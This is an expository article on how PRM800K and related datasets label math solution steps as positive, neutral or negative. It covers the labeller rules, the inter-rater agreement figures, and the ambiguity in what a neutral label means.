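# Positive, neutral and negative step labels in human-graded math solutions

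## How people grade a model's solution step by step

A language model usually solves a math problem by writing out its working line by line and ending with an answer. A person grading the solution can check only the answer or mark each line of the working. Researchers collect marks for single lines mainly to train other models to grade. The simplest datasets use two marks, right and wrong. PRM800K, the best known of these datasets, which OpenAI released in 2023, uses three marks, positive, negative and neutral. The neutral mark is harder to use because anyone counting errors or training a grader has to decide how to treat it.

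### Why the final answer is not enough

The main attraction of grading by final answers is that a program can check them instantly. But a model can get the right answer by reasoning that makes no sense. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The problem is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then reached the correct answer, 12, by writing that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplying 6 by 2.

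*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted cases like this into six types, using the output of a small model trained only on whether its answers were right. Sometimes the numbers happen to work out, as when a solver cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4. Sometimes the error doesn't affect the answer because of what the question asks, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks for |x|. The most common type, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

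Stronger models also reach right answers through unsound working, though it is hard to say how often. Mang and colleagues gave several of them 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right for bad reasons. Unsound working lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of how the questions were picked, these rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found a similarly wide spread among newer models on hard science and math questions, with 8.2% to 44.1% of credited answers coming from shortcuts such as numerical search or guessing and checking. However, a shortcut is a different fault from a false step. If a model finds six consecutive primes by trying candidates near the right size, every line may be true, and someone grading line by line might find nothing to mark wrong.

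Uesato and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same model on grade-school problems. The model got 23.5% of final answers wrong when trained only on whether its answers were right, and 22.3% wrong when trained to imitate solutions written by people. Among the problems answered correctly, however, the first version made at least one faulty step in 19.8% of cases and the second in 11.4%. These step-error rates are noisy. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must agree that there is an error, and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

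### Steps, generators and reward models

A step is a part of a written solution that receives its own label. In PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), each step is one line. The researchers trained the generator, the language model that writes the solutions, to use this format. They had a model write solutions to practice problems, kept those with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them for a single pass to teach it the layout rather than new mathematics.

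A reward model is a separate model that scores what the generator writes. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution. It is trained on solutions marked right or wrong, usually by an automatic check of the final answer, so the face-mask solution above would be marked right. A "wrong" mark is not very informative either, because it doesn't show where the error is, and the ORM has to infer that.

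A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues' PRM reads the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then gives a probability that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied each solution's step scores together, so one doubtful step can substantially lower the total score. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.405.

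The usual test of a reward model is best-of-N. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks whether its answer is right. Lightman and colleagues tested values of N up to 1,860. At that maximum, their PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems, beating both their ORM and a majority vote among the answers. Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so a PRM does no better on it by picking a sound solution over one that reached the right answer by luck.

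### Marking the first mistake

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the earlier, two-way scheme to grade solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They showed each annotator a problem, the dataset's reference solution and a solution by their own model, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Their instructions defined a major mistake as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

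They used the position of the first major mistake to label every step. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. This is called first-error labelling. Each label describes the solution up to that step, so a correct multiplication in line 6 is labelled incorrect if line 4 contains a major mistake.

It also means that a step can be labeled "correct" even if nobody thought it was useful. Suppose line 2 only restates the question. It contains nothing false and the solver can continue from it, so it isn't a major mistake under the definition. The annotator passes over it while looking for the first error, and it gets the same label in the training data as the line that solves the problem.

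Why not have people judge the later steps as well? The usual reason is that nobody is quite sure what "correct" would mean there. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark in which models must find the earliest error in a solution, leaves the later steps out on these grounds: a deduction from a false premise can be a good deduction and still belong to a solution that has gone wrong. First-error labels have remained a standard training target. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write it down explicitly. Let $r_t$ be the PRM's probability that step $t$ is correct. If the first error is at step $j$, training pushes up

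$$\log(1 - r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t .$$

The objective is higher when the PRM gives step $j$ a low probability of being correct and every earlier step a high one. The objective has no term for the steps after $j$. If the solution has no error, the first term drops out and the sum runs over all the steps.

Uesato and colleagues collected 1,560 labelled solutions and 9,856 step labels, a little over six per solution. To get the most from a small budget, they picked problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others. The remaining annotators agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was.

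Raters agreed much less when the final answer was right. On those solutions, two raters gave the same verdict on the working as a whole 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Uesato and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a wrong answer often comes with a fairly clear mistake, while faults in a solution with a right answer can be subtler. In one of their examples, an annotator rejected a solution because of a blank step just before the final answer, but Uesato and colleagues would have passed it. The annotator had only two labels to choose from, and a blank step is neither true nor false.

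The step labels improved final answers only slightly. When Uesato and colleagues used reward models to choose among solutions by their imitation-trained model, the final-answer error rate was 14.1% with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Lightman and colleagues later attributed the narrow gap mainly to the small number of labels; their own experiment had about eighty times as many.

### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

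For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, whose problems are much harder than GSM8K's, and to a generator built on GPT-4. The raw release has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, they removed labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that labellers could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Those problems include 4,500 from MATH's test set, so the researchers kept the remaining 500 test problems for evaluation.

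The labels were collected in two phases. In phase 1, which supplied about 5% of them, labellers saw several candidates for the next step of a solution and rated them all. The solution then continued from one of the good candidates. If all of them were bad, the labeller could write a step. This was slow work. The candidates often repeated one another, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress towards an answer.

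In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance. A labeller read each solution from the top, rated each step, and stopped at the first negative one. Lightman and colleagues kept this stopping rule partly to limit labelling costs and partly to allow a clean comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution. If a solution is incorrect, both show that it contains a mistake, but step labels also show where it is.

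Lightman and colleagues ran phase 2 in ten rounds, which they called generations. In each round, they ranked newly written solutions with their best process reward model (PRM) so far and gave the labellers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels and began the next round. They reasoned that the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so a label there should teach it more than a label on an obvious blunder. They never tested this at full scale because human labels cost too much. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM standing in for the human labellers, a similar selection rule made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as random selection did.

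The selection strongly affects the data. In phase 1, 85.1% of the solutions reach the correct answer, compared with 13.2% in phase 2, but the share of correct steps rises from 58.6% to 74.1%. This is roughly what the procedure should produce, because phase 1 labellers also rated the rejected alternatives, while a wrong solution in phase 2 contributes all its acceptable early steps and none of the steps after its first mistake. Readers can't infer GPT-4's ordinary error rate from PRM800K, because its wrong solutions were deliberately sought out.

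Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the correct final answer to each problem because it sometimes helps people notice their own misunderstandings. They left out reference solutions, which Uesato and colleagues had shown their annotators, to avoid tying labellers to one way of solving a problem. Before phase 2, every labeller had to grade 30 test questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers also included unannounced test questions in every round.

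This work is now some years old. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that researchers now commonly train process reward models (PRMs) on labels that software produces, by sampling many continuations of a solution or by asking a stronger model, and that some recent PRMs write out their reasoning before they judge a step. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the uses of PRMs: checking solutions, guiding a model's search for a solution, helping a model correct itself and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning.

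PRM800K has stayed in use through these changes. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) takes hard training cases from it for a PRM that ends each analysis with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Gadetsky and colleagues train on PRM800K's solutions but don't use the human labels.

Under first-error labelling, a step that is true but makes no progress counts as correct by default. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark such steps as neutral, and stored the labels as +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. They say they allowed the neutral label to put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. Everyone who has used the labels since has had to decide whether to count a neutral step as correct, count it as an error, or leave it out.

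## The rules labellers followed for the three labels

OpenAI published its instructions to PRM800K's labellers with the dataset. In the instructions for phase 2, which produced most of the labels, positive, neutral and negative are called Great, Okay and Bad. Labellers checked each step for a list of faults, any one of which made it Bad. If they found none, they chose between Great and Okay by deciding whether the step had added anything to the solution. The labels are therefore not really a scale from excellent to poor, although their names suggest one.

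### Four questions about each step

OpenAI listed the criteria separately for each label. In the order in which a labeller could apply them, they amount to four questions:

1. Is everything in the step true? One wrong statement makes the step Bad, even if the rest is right.
2. Can the labeller check it in about 30 seconds? If not, it is Bad.
3. Does it make sense at this point in the solution? Gibberish, off-topic remarks, unreasonable plans, circular reasoning and obvious dead ends are all Bad.
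4. Does it add anything? If it does, it is Great. If it only repeats, stalls or fills space, it is Okay.

Within the time limit in question 2, labellers could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem, such as a trigonometric identity, if a quick Google search would find it. If the theorem was more obscure, or if they felt they needed pencil and paper, they marked the step Bad because the solver hadn't explained it well enough. OpenAI let labellers take longer in areas where they were rusty. The label still depends partly on the labeller, since someone who does number theory every week may accept a line that a colleague would have to work through by hand.

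Under Question 3, a step was also Bad if the solution relied on a missing graph or an external link, or if the step led into a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop. A step that pointed out an earlier, unnoticed mistake belonged in the solution and could be Great.

For question 4, the standard was whether a smart person might reasonably try the step. OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from failed attempts, so a step in the wrong direction could still be Great as long as the direction wasn't obviously wrong. For example, if a solver tries a substitution in an integral and finds three lines later that it has made the integral harder, the line that introduced the substitution can still be Great. Lightman and colleagues give a stricter definition in a short summary in an appendix to their paper, where a positive step must meet all the conditions for neutral and also progress towards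 the solution.

Okay steps are true and fit the context but add nothing to the solution. OpenAI's examples include repeating a fact or the problem itself, offering encouragement ("Great job!") and complaining that the problem is hard. The label also covers steps that make progress, but so slowly that the solver is putting off the decisive step.

Labellers treated a line beginning "Answer:" as the end of the solution and marked it Bad if the solution was incomplete. The final answer also had to follow clearly from the working, so a labeller could reject a correct number that the earlier lines didn't support.

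### Why "negative" does not mean "false"

Only question 1 is about truth, so a count of mathematical errors based on PRM800K's −1 labels will include some true statements. For example, a single line that correctly factors a long polynomial with no working is true, but it is still Bad if the labeller would need pencil and paper to confirm it. A true remark about triangles in the middle of a problem about primes is also Bad.

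In phase 2, labellers stopped at the first negative step, whether it was false or only had one of these other faults. The reason for stopping appears in the released data as "found_error" in both cases, so a step that looks like an error there may only have skipped some working.

It's impossible to tell from the labels alone how many negative steps are true. In the data format that OpenAI documents, each rated step has its text, its rating and a flag for steps that the labeller didn't know how to judge. After marking a step Bad, labellers commented on several AI-written explanations of the mistake and wrote their own if none was right, but the format has no field for these explanations. Without them, a researcher would have to regrade a sample of negative steps for truth alone to estimate how many are false.

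OpenAI illustrates the format with a solution whose first negative step is plainly false. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In the third line, the solver writes that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, but 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. The solver eventually gives 320,000 as the answer instead of the correct 40,000. A labeller who saw only cases like this one could take "Bad" to mean "false" and still label them correctly.

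Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the broad meaning of Bad in *VersaPRM*. They condensed the criteria into a prompt for an AI labeller, which they used on solutions to multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. The prompt defines BAD steps to include hard-to-verify, off-topic and circular steps as well as false ones. The resulting dataset lists 47,163 steps as "incorrect", one for each solution in which the labeller found a BAD step. Under the prompt's criteria, some of those steps could be true but badly explained. The prompt also defines GOOD and OK, but the labeller only has to give the position of the first BAD step, so it never has to choose between GOOD and OK.

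### Cases on the border

OpenAI's most detailed example is about the border between Great and Okay. The problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the solver starts by listing powers of 2. The last digits run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat, and because 10,000 is divisible by 4, the answer is 6. The first few lines are Great because they help to reveal the pattern. If the solver keeps listing powers without noticing the pattern, the lines become Okay. OpenAI let the labeller decide where between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the label should change.

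The line 2⁹ = 512 is as true and as easy to check as 2³ = 8. It gets a lower label only because of the lines before it, so labellers couldn't assign that label from the step's text alone. If the list went on long enough, labellers would presumably start marking the lines Bad under the rule about repetitive patterns. OpenAI didn't specify how many lines that would take.

The permitted range is wide enough to cause a good deal of disagreement. If a solution lists the powers from 2¹ to 2⁹, one labeller might switch to Okay at 2⁶ while another would wait until 2¹⁰. They would label four of the nine lines differently, even though both followed the instructions.

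Some steps can fit more than one label. In a problem about n!, for example, a solver might begin by writing that n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. OpenAI accepted Great, because remembering the definition is the first step towards a solution, and Okay, because everyone already knows the definition. It told labellers to use their judgement in such cases and said that they didn't need to be fully systematic.

If a step added only a tiny amount of insight, labellers could call it Great or Okay depending on the context and the other suggestions they had seen. The same step could therefore get a Great beside weaker alternatives in phase 1 but an Okay on its own in phase 2, where labellers rated alternatives only after the first mistake.

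The greatest-common-factor solution contains an example of this kind of judgement. Its first line restates the problem, and the labeller rated it 0, as the instructions require. The second line proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for shared factors. The labeller also rated this 0, though the reference solution uses the same method and OpenAI counted setting a direction as a form of insight. Another labeller could have defended a +1. The labeller then rated four alternatives to the mistaken third line, giving three of them 0 and one −1. One of the alternatives rated 0 proposed finding the prime factors of 200,000 with a factor tree. This labeller seems to have wanted a result before giving credit, and the rules don't clearly forbid that.

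The choice between Okay and Bad can also depend on the labeller's judgment. In OpenAI's example, the remark "Hey, listen, this was great!" is Okay if the labeller finds the tone appropriate and Bad if they find it a strange way to talk about math. A Bad label would give the remark the same −1 as a false equation and, in phase 2, end the labelling of the solution.

Irrelevant calculations can be just as hard to label. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) gives an example in which Mr. Doe buys 10 concert tickets at $40 each, Mr. Benson buys 12 with a discount, and the question is how much Mr. Benson paid. The solver first works out that Mr. Doe paid $400, which is correct and easy to check. Under OpenAI's rules, this step could be Okay because it adds nothing, or Bad because it is off-topic. The paper treats relevance as a separate test from mathematical accuracy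 and acknowledges that judging it is inherently subjective. The relevance test was meant to catch the clear cases, where a step departs from the problem entirely.

OpenAI's last worked example is the equation x² + x = 0. The solver first rewrites it as x(x + 1) = 0, which counts as Great. The solver then says that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. OpenAI calls this step "good", since it states nothing wrong, or "maybe okay", since it leaves some confusion about what happens when x is 0. The final step, which gives the answer x = −1, is Bad because the solution is incomplete. The solver never considered x = 0, which also solves the equation.

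It is a little odd that the division step in the middle might be labelled Okay, since it doesn't repeat anything and gets the solver closer to an answer. Its fault is a slight risk of misleading the reader, which OpenAI's general description of Okay doesn't mention. Two steps can therefore both get a 0 when one is empty and the other is useful but slightly confusing.

The same example shows which step gets the −1 when a solver leaves something out. A solver who sets aside the case x = 0 can still come back to it, so the omission becomes an error only when the solver stops. OpenAI includes two proof versions of the problem, in which the solver has to show that the solutions are integers. If the solver forgets x = 0, the closing "QED" is Bad. If the solver adds that the remaining case, x = 0, is also an integer, every line is Great, including the line that divides by x, which was "good" or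 "maybe okay" in the versions where the solver forgets x = 0.

### The Unsure option

A labeller who couldn't decide between Great and Okay, or between Okay and Bad, was supposed to pick whichever label seemed justifiable. OpenAI provided an Unsure option for steps that didn't fit any of its criteria. It asked labellers to use this option sparingly, and planned to review the steps marked Unsure and update the instructions.

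Labellers were meant to flag a step they didn't know how to label, rather than rate it okay. The released data store this flag in a separate field from the rating, which can be −1, 0 or +1. OpenAI notes that labellers rarely used the flag. A 0 normally means the labeller judged the step acceptable but thought it added little, although the paper also describes neutral as a label for ambiguity.

Labellers could report that a problem was broken, or give up on the whole task if it was taking too long or the instructions were unclear. The data record these as separate reasons for ending the work, not as neutral labels.

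### How well the borders were tested

Labellers had to pass a 30-question screening before phase 2. In each round, Lightman and colleagues also mixed 10 to 20 quality-control problems in with the ordinary work. They removed labellers whose labelling quality slipped too far and used the common mistakes to prepare teaching material for the others.

These tests all concerned the Bad label. For each test solution, the researchers marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, then checked whether labellers did so. Going by that description, the choice between Great and Okay didn't affect the result. A labeller could pass while calling every restatement of a problem Great or marking half of the useful steps Okay. OpenAI had some protection against labellers who missed or invented errors, but no comparable protection against labellers who used their own standard to separate positive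 steps from neutral ones.

Quality control was easier for Uesato and colleagues, who used only two labels. They had 20% of their solutions labelled twice, which let them measure agreement between labellers. Lightman and colleagues give a pass mark for agreement with the researchers, but no figure for agreement between labellers, on neutral steps or any others.

Related work gives some idea of what such a figure might look like. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), a study of wasted steps in model reasoning, points out that necessity and conciseness can be harder to define consistently than correctness. There is some support for this in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), where people judged models that carry out tasks on a computer. The measure of agreement was again Cohen's kappa, which has the formula

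$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa was 0.57 for whether the model had achieved its goal. For whether its steps had been reasonable, it was 0.45 or 0.36, depending on how the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. The annotators then read an automatic verifier's scores and reasoning and judged again. Their disagreements about outcomes fell from 21 to 18, but their disagreements about whether the steps were reasonable stayed at 28.

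*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) reports a lower figure, though its raters were two AI models. Kim and colleagues trained a PRM for a system that answers factual questions by alternating between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. They had an open model, QwQ-32B, label each step GOOD or BAD. To check the labels, they gave 500 of those steps to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, with the same rubric. The rubric has no neutral label. A step that only restates the question or repeats earlier reasoning is BAD, so the line between GOOD and BAD partly matches PRM800K's line between Great and Okay.

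| Type of step | Steps compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

The two models agreed on 56% of reasoning steps, barely better than chance. The kappa of 0.12 implies that they would have agreed on about half of these steps by luck. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of judging whether a passage of reasoning provides new and useful information.

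That explanation is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence about PRM800K. With only 50 steps, a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from −0.15 to 0.4, so the true agreement could be nil or modest. Invented facts also count as BAD under the rubric for reasoning steps, and some of the disagreements may have been about those. The researchers also checked 50 complete trajectories themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps, but they don't break that figure down by type of step. Mathematical steps also differ from these steps because a reader can often tell that a line merely copies the one above it.

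*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme closer to PRM800K's. People assigned +1, 0 or −1 to 8,509 steps taken by models that use tools such as search engines and command lines. The 0 label covers restatements that add no new insight, much as in PRM800K. It also covers actions with an unclear outcome and failures that the model couldn't avoid, such as a valid web address that returns an error. Two experts labelled each sequence of steps independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

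This agreement probably supports the three-way scheme as a whole, but it is very weak evidence about the neutral label. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, according to the breakdown that Fan and colleagues give, and the experts disagreed on 10.9% of all steps. They could therefore have disagreed on every neutral step and still have reached the same overall figure. A labelling rule also made agreement easier. Once a model had made an error, annotators had to give −1 to every later step that depended on it, so two experts who agreed on where an error began would agree on many of the following labels almost automatically.

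Fan and colleagues also gave the experts official solutions and labels from three language models, because pilot studies had shown that the harder tasks led to inconsistent labels. They later had a separate group label 100 of the sequences without the models' labels, and this group matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. However, one would also expect the five-point drop in agreement if both experts had leaned slightly towards the same model suggestions.

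When Fan and colleagues asked language models to assign the labels, the two models they examined closely had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they most often mistook for positive ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the model does or doesn't use a document it has found. Math solutions pose the same difficulty. A line that restates a condition of the problem may seem to contribute nothing until the solver uses that condition five lines later, and a labeller rating each line in turn may not know that this will happen.

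The evidence is mixed on whether usefulness is harder to judge than correctness. In *NaturalProver* (2022), annotators judged the steps of mathematical proofs written by language models, and their agreement was relatively low on both. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) reports the opposite of what the PRO-Step figures would suggest. Its annotators first decided which steps in an answer were substantive and then whether those steps were sound. They disagreed about whether a step was substantive in only 13 answers, or 0.5%, and about soundness in 595, or 22.9%. Some of that gap may exist because the first question was easy. If "substantive" only has to separate reasoning from filler, it is much easier to judge than whether the sixth power of 2 still adds something. The result does suggest that labellers can agree on the emptiest neutral steps, such as "Great job!", and that steps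 that add a little are the hard ones to label.

PRM800K contains the data to test directly whether labellers agreed on Great and Okay. OpenAI gave the 30 screening questions and the quality-control questions to every labeller, and the raw release marks these questions and includes an anonymous code for each labeller. A researcher could compare different labellers' ratings of the same step and calculate a kappa for Great against Okay without using the OpenAI researchers' gold labels. The comparison would have to stop at the first step that either labeller marked Bad, because that labeller would have rated nothing after it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

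## What a neutral label says about a step

Anyone who counts errors in PRM800K needs to know whether a neutral label (0) means that a step is correct or that the labeller couldn't say. Lightman and colleagues give some support to both readings, because they define neutral twice. In the main text of their paper, a neutral label "indicates ambiguity", and the step may be "subtly misleading" or "a poor suggestion that is technically still valid". In an appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and a step is "positive if it is neutral and also progresses towards the solution".

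### Where the definitions disagree

The main text also defines a positive step as correct and reasonable, and a negative step as incorrect or unreasonable. Read strictly, these two definitions cover every step, so neutral can only be a label for steps whose correctness or reasonableness is hard to determine. In the appendix, neutral is a separate category for acceptable steps that make no progress. Acceptable steps that do make progress are positive, and unacceptable steps are negative.

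A line that restates the problem is correct and a reasonable way to start, so it is positive under the main text's definitions and neutral under the appendix's. Now suppose a solver proposes to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ by writing out all 3,011 digits. The plan is valid in principle, so under the main text's definition it is neutral, as a poor suggestion. The appendix requires a neutral step to be reasonable, so a labeller who thought the plan unreasonable would have to mark it negative.

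### Checking the definitions against the instructions

The ambiguity definition fits badly with the instructions that labellers followed. OpenAI gave them a separate Unsure option, which would have been mostly redundant if a 0 already recorded doubt. The instructions also classed hard-to-check steps as Bad, so labellers didn't need a 0 to record doubt about whether a step was true. Some labellers probably used Okay as a compromise when they were torn, but OpenAI didn't instruct them to.

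The ambiguity definition works better if "ambiguous" describes the step rather than the labeller's state of mind. A labeller can be sure that a line is true and also sure that it will confuse someone, as with the division step in OpenAI's x² + x = 0 example. Unsure would be the wrong choice there, since the labeller has no doubts. This narrower definition is compatible with the instructions, but it covers only a small part of what they class as Okay.

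The progress definition has a different problem. If every neutral step is correct, treating neutral steps as negative would count true statements as errors. That is never reasonable, yet Lightman and colleagues left open whether to treat neutral steps as positive or negative.

Negative probably never meant only "false", and a researcher who wants a reward model to prefer solutions that make progress could sensibly treat stalling as negative too. That choice depends on what the model should reward, so checking the math again wouldn't settle it. On this view, the word "ambiguity" is less strange, because a correct step that doesn't advance the solution is ambiguous when the only labels are good and bad.

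This explains the option for training and scoring. It doesn't help anyone count the steps that contain mistakes, because neutral steps contain none under the progress definition.

### One scale for two questions

A grader can judge a step separately on validity (whether it is free of mathematical and logical error) and progress (whether it moves the solution towards the answer). These are easy to confuse on a scale of −1, 0 and +1, which looks as if it measures a single quality, with 0 halfway between wrong and right. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) built a grader called ReasonEval around this distinction. It scores each step for validity and redundancy, where a redundant step is valid but does nothing to solve the problem.

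For the equation x² + x = 0, the four combinations of validity and progress look like this:

| | Makes progress | Makes no progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Positive: factoring it as x(x + 1) = 0 | Neutral: writing the equation out again |
| **Invalid** | Negative: factoring it as x(x − 1) = 0 | Negative: claiming that the equation is linear |

Both combinations in the bottom row get −1, so the label doesn't show that x(x − 1) = 0 is the right idea with one wrong sign. Both steps in the top row are valid, but the one that makes progress gets +1 and the other gets 0. The three labels are equally spaced, even though a step drops from +1 to 0 for lack of progress and from 0 to −1 for being invalid.

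Averaging the ratings loses more information. A solution with one positive and one negative step has a mean rating of 0, and so does a solution that restates the problem twice, though only the first contains an error.

The table simplifies the data, since OpenAI's labellers also gave −1 to valid steps that were off-topic or hard to check. A step can also be valid without making progress. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to grade models' working, treats validity and usefulness as independent criteria. It illustrates usefulness with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 5 = 9 is just as valid, but no combination of 6, 7 and 9 makes 24.

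The step 4 + 5 = 9 could still be rated Great as a reasonable attempt under OpenAI's more forgiving instructions, so a +1 doesn't guarantee that a step is on a path to the answer.

### The greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000

The documentation of *PRM800K* gives every rating for the solution that finds the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, so we can try both definitions on real labels. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵. Since 20! contains 18 factors of 2 and four of 5, the answer is 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

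The model factored 200,000 incorrectly in its third line, then factored 20! correctly and took the lower power of each shared prime. The same method would have led to the correct answer if the model had factored 200,000 correctly.

The labeller rated the first three lines and four alternatives to the third:

| Step | Rating | Valid? | Progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1: the goal is the largest integer that divides both numbers | 0 | Yes | No |
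| Line 2: one way is to factor both numbers and look for common factors | 0 | Yes | Arguably, because it names the method |
| Line 3: 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 | No | Right idea, wrong result |
| Alternative: a factorial is a multiple of every number up to "it" | 0 | Depends on what "it" means | A little |
| Alternative: use a factor tree, followed by the false factorisation | −1 | No | Right idea, wrong result |
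| Alternative: use a factor tree | 0 | Yes | Arguably, because it sets a direction |
| Alternative: a factorial is divisible by every prime up to its input | 0 | Yes | Arguably, because it shows which primes to count |

OpenAI, which built the dataset, comments that line 1 gets a 0 because it "isn't incorrect, but it does not make any progress". This is almost exactly the appendix's definition applied to an actual label, and it is the clearest single piece of evidence for the progress definition.

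The two factor-tree steps begin with the same words, but one goes on to the false factorisation and gets −1, while the other stops after naming the tool and gets 0. This labeller evidently considered an error enough to make an otherwise acceptable step negative, but didn't give a step +1 just for avoiding the error.

Whether "I can use a factor tree" deserved a +1 is debatable. It set a direction, and a factor tree would have led to the factorisation the solver needed. But line 2 had already proposed factoring both numbers, so the labeller may have thought naming a tool added nothing.

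One of the steps labelled 0 has ambiguous wording. If "it" in the first alternative means 20, the step is true, because 20! is a multiple of every number up to 20. If "it" means the factorial, the step is false, because 4! is 24, which isn't a multiple of 5. A labeller could have given this step a 0 under either definition. That isn't true of line 1, whose meaning is clear.

### A counting problem from phase 1

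*Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) gives the labels for a messier solution, from phase 1. The problem asks how many two-digit numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. These numbers are 8n + 2 for n from 1 to 12, so the answer is 12. One labeller gave the candidate steps 35 ratings: 14 of +1, 13 of 0 and 8 of −1.

The solver decided to plug in values of n. "Let's try n=2" got +1, while "Let's try n=3", which the generator produced three times, got 0 each time. Both steps are equally clear and valid, so doubt can't explain the different labels. The difference could be explained by how much each step advances the solution, because by n = 3 the solver is starting to stall and should be looking for the point where the numbers reach three digits.

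Other zeros fit the ambiguity definition better. At the start, the labeller gave +1 to a line that restated the task as counting positive two-digit integers that are 2 more than a multiple of 8, and 0 to two shorter versions that left out "two-digit". Without that condition there are infinitely many such numbers, so the shorter versions are slightly misleading if taken literally. The labeller may also have seen them as weaker copies of the +1 line.

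Some ratings fit neither definition. Near the end of one solution, a candidate step that correctly gave the count as 12 got 0, while another with almost the same sentence followed by a formal answer line got +1. Stating the right answer seems like progress, but perhaps the labeller gave the first step 0 because it didn't finish the solution.

Two of the 13 candidates labelled 0 make false statements. One describes 26 as a three-digit integer. The other claims that every integer of the form 8n + 2 has two digits. The labeller gave −1 to a nearly identical claim in the same list of candidates, so this 0 was probably a slip.

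That list contained six zeros and one −1, and the labeller rejected every candidate. The labeller wrote a new step instead, which was to keep plugging in numbers until one had three digits. According to the dataset's documentation, labellers could do this only if every candidate was negative. OpenAI may have had a different rule in July 2022, when the labeller submitted the solution, or the interface may not have enforced this one. Either way, the solution went on as if the neutral steps had been unacceptable.

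### Which definition the labels favour

On the whole, the labels fit the progress definition better. That definition explains why "Let's try n=3" got a 0, and OpenAI used it in its documentation to explain a 0.

The dataset as a whole also provides some evidence that more than a few labellers marked restatements neutral. Xia and colleagues trained ReasonEval on PRM800K and ran it on solutions by two families of math models, Abel and WizardMath. Abel's solutions usually scored higher for redundancy, which Xia and colleagues attributed to Abel's tendency to restate the problem first. ReasonEval probably would not have learned to connect restatements with the neutral label if only a few labellers had made that connection.

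Xia and colleagues also found higher redundancy scores in solutions with wrong answers. They suggest that a model makes more aimless attempts when it isn't sure how to solve a problem. That is plausible, but the same result would follow from the ambiguity definition, because labellers would have had more doubts about the steps of a solution that was going wrong.

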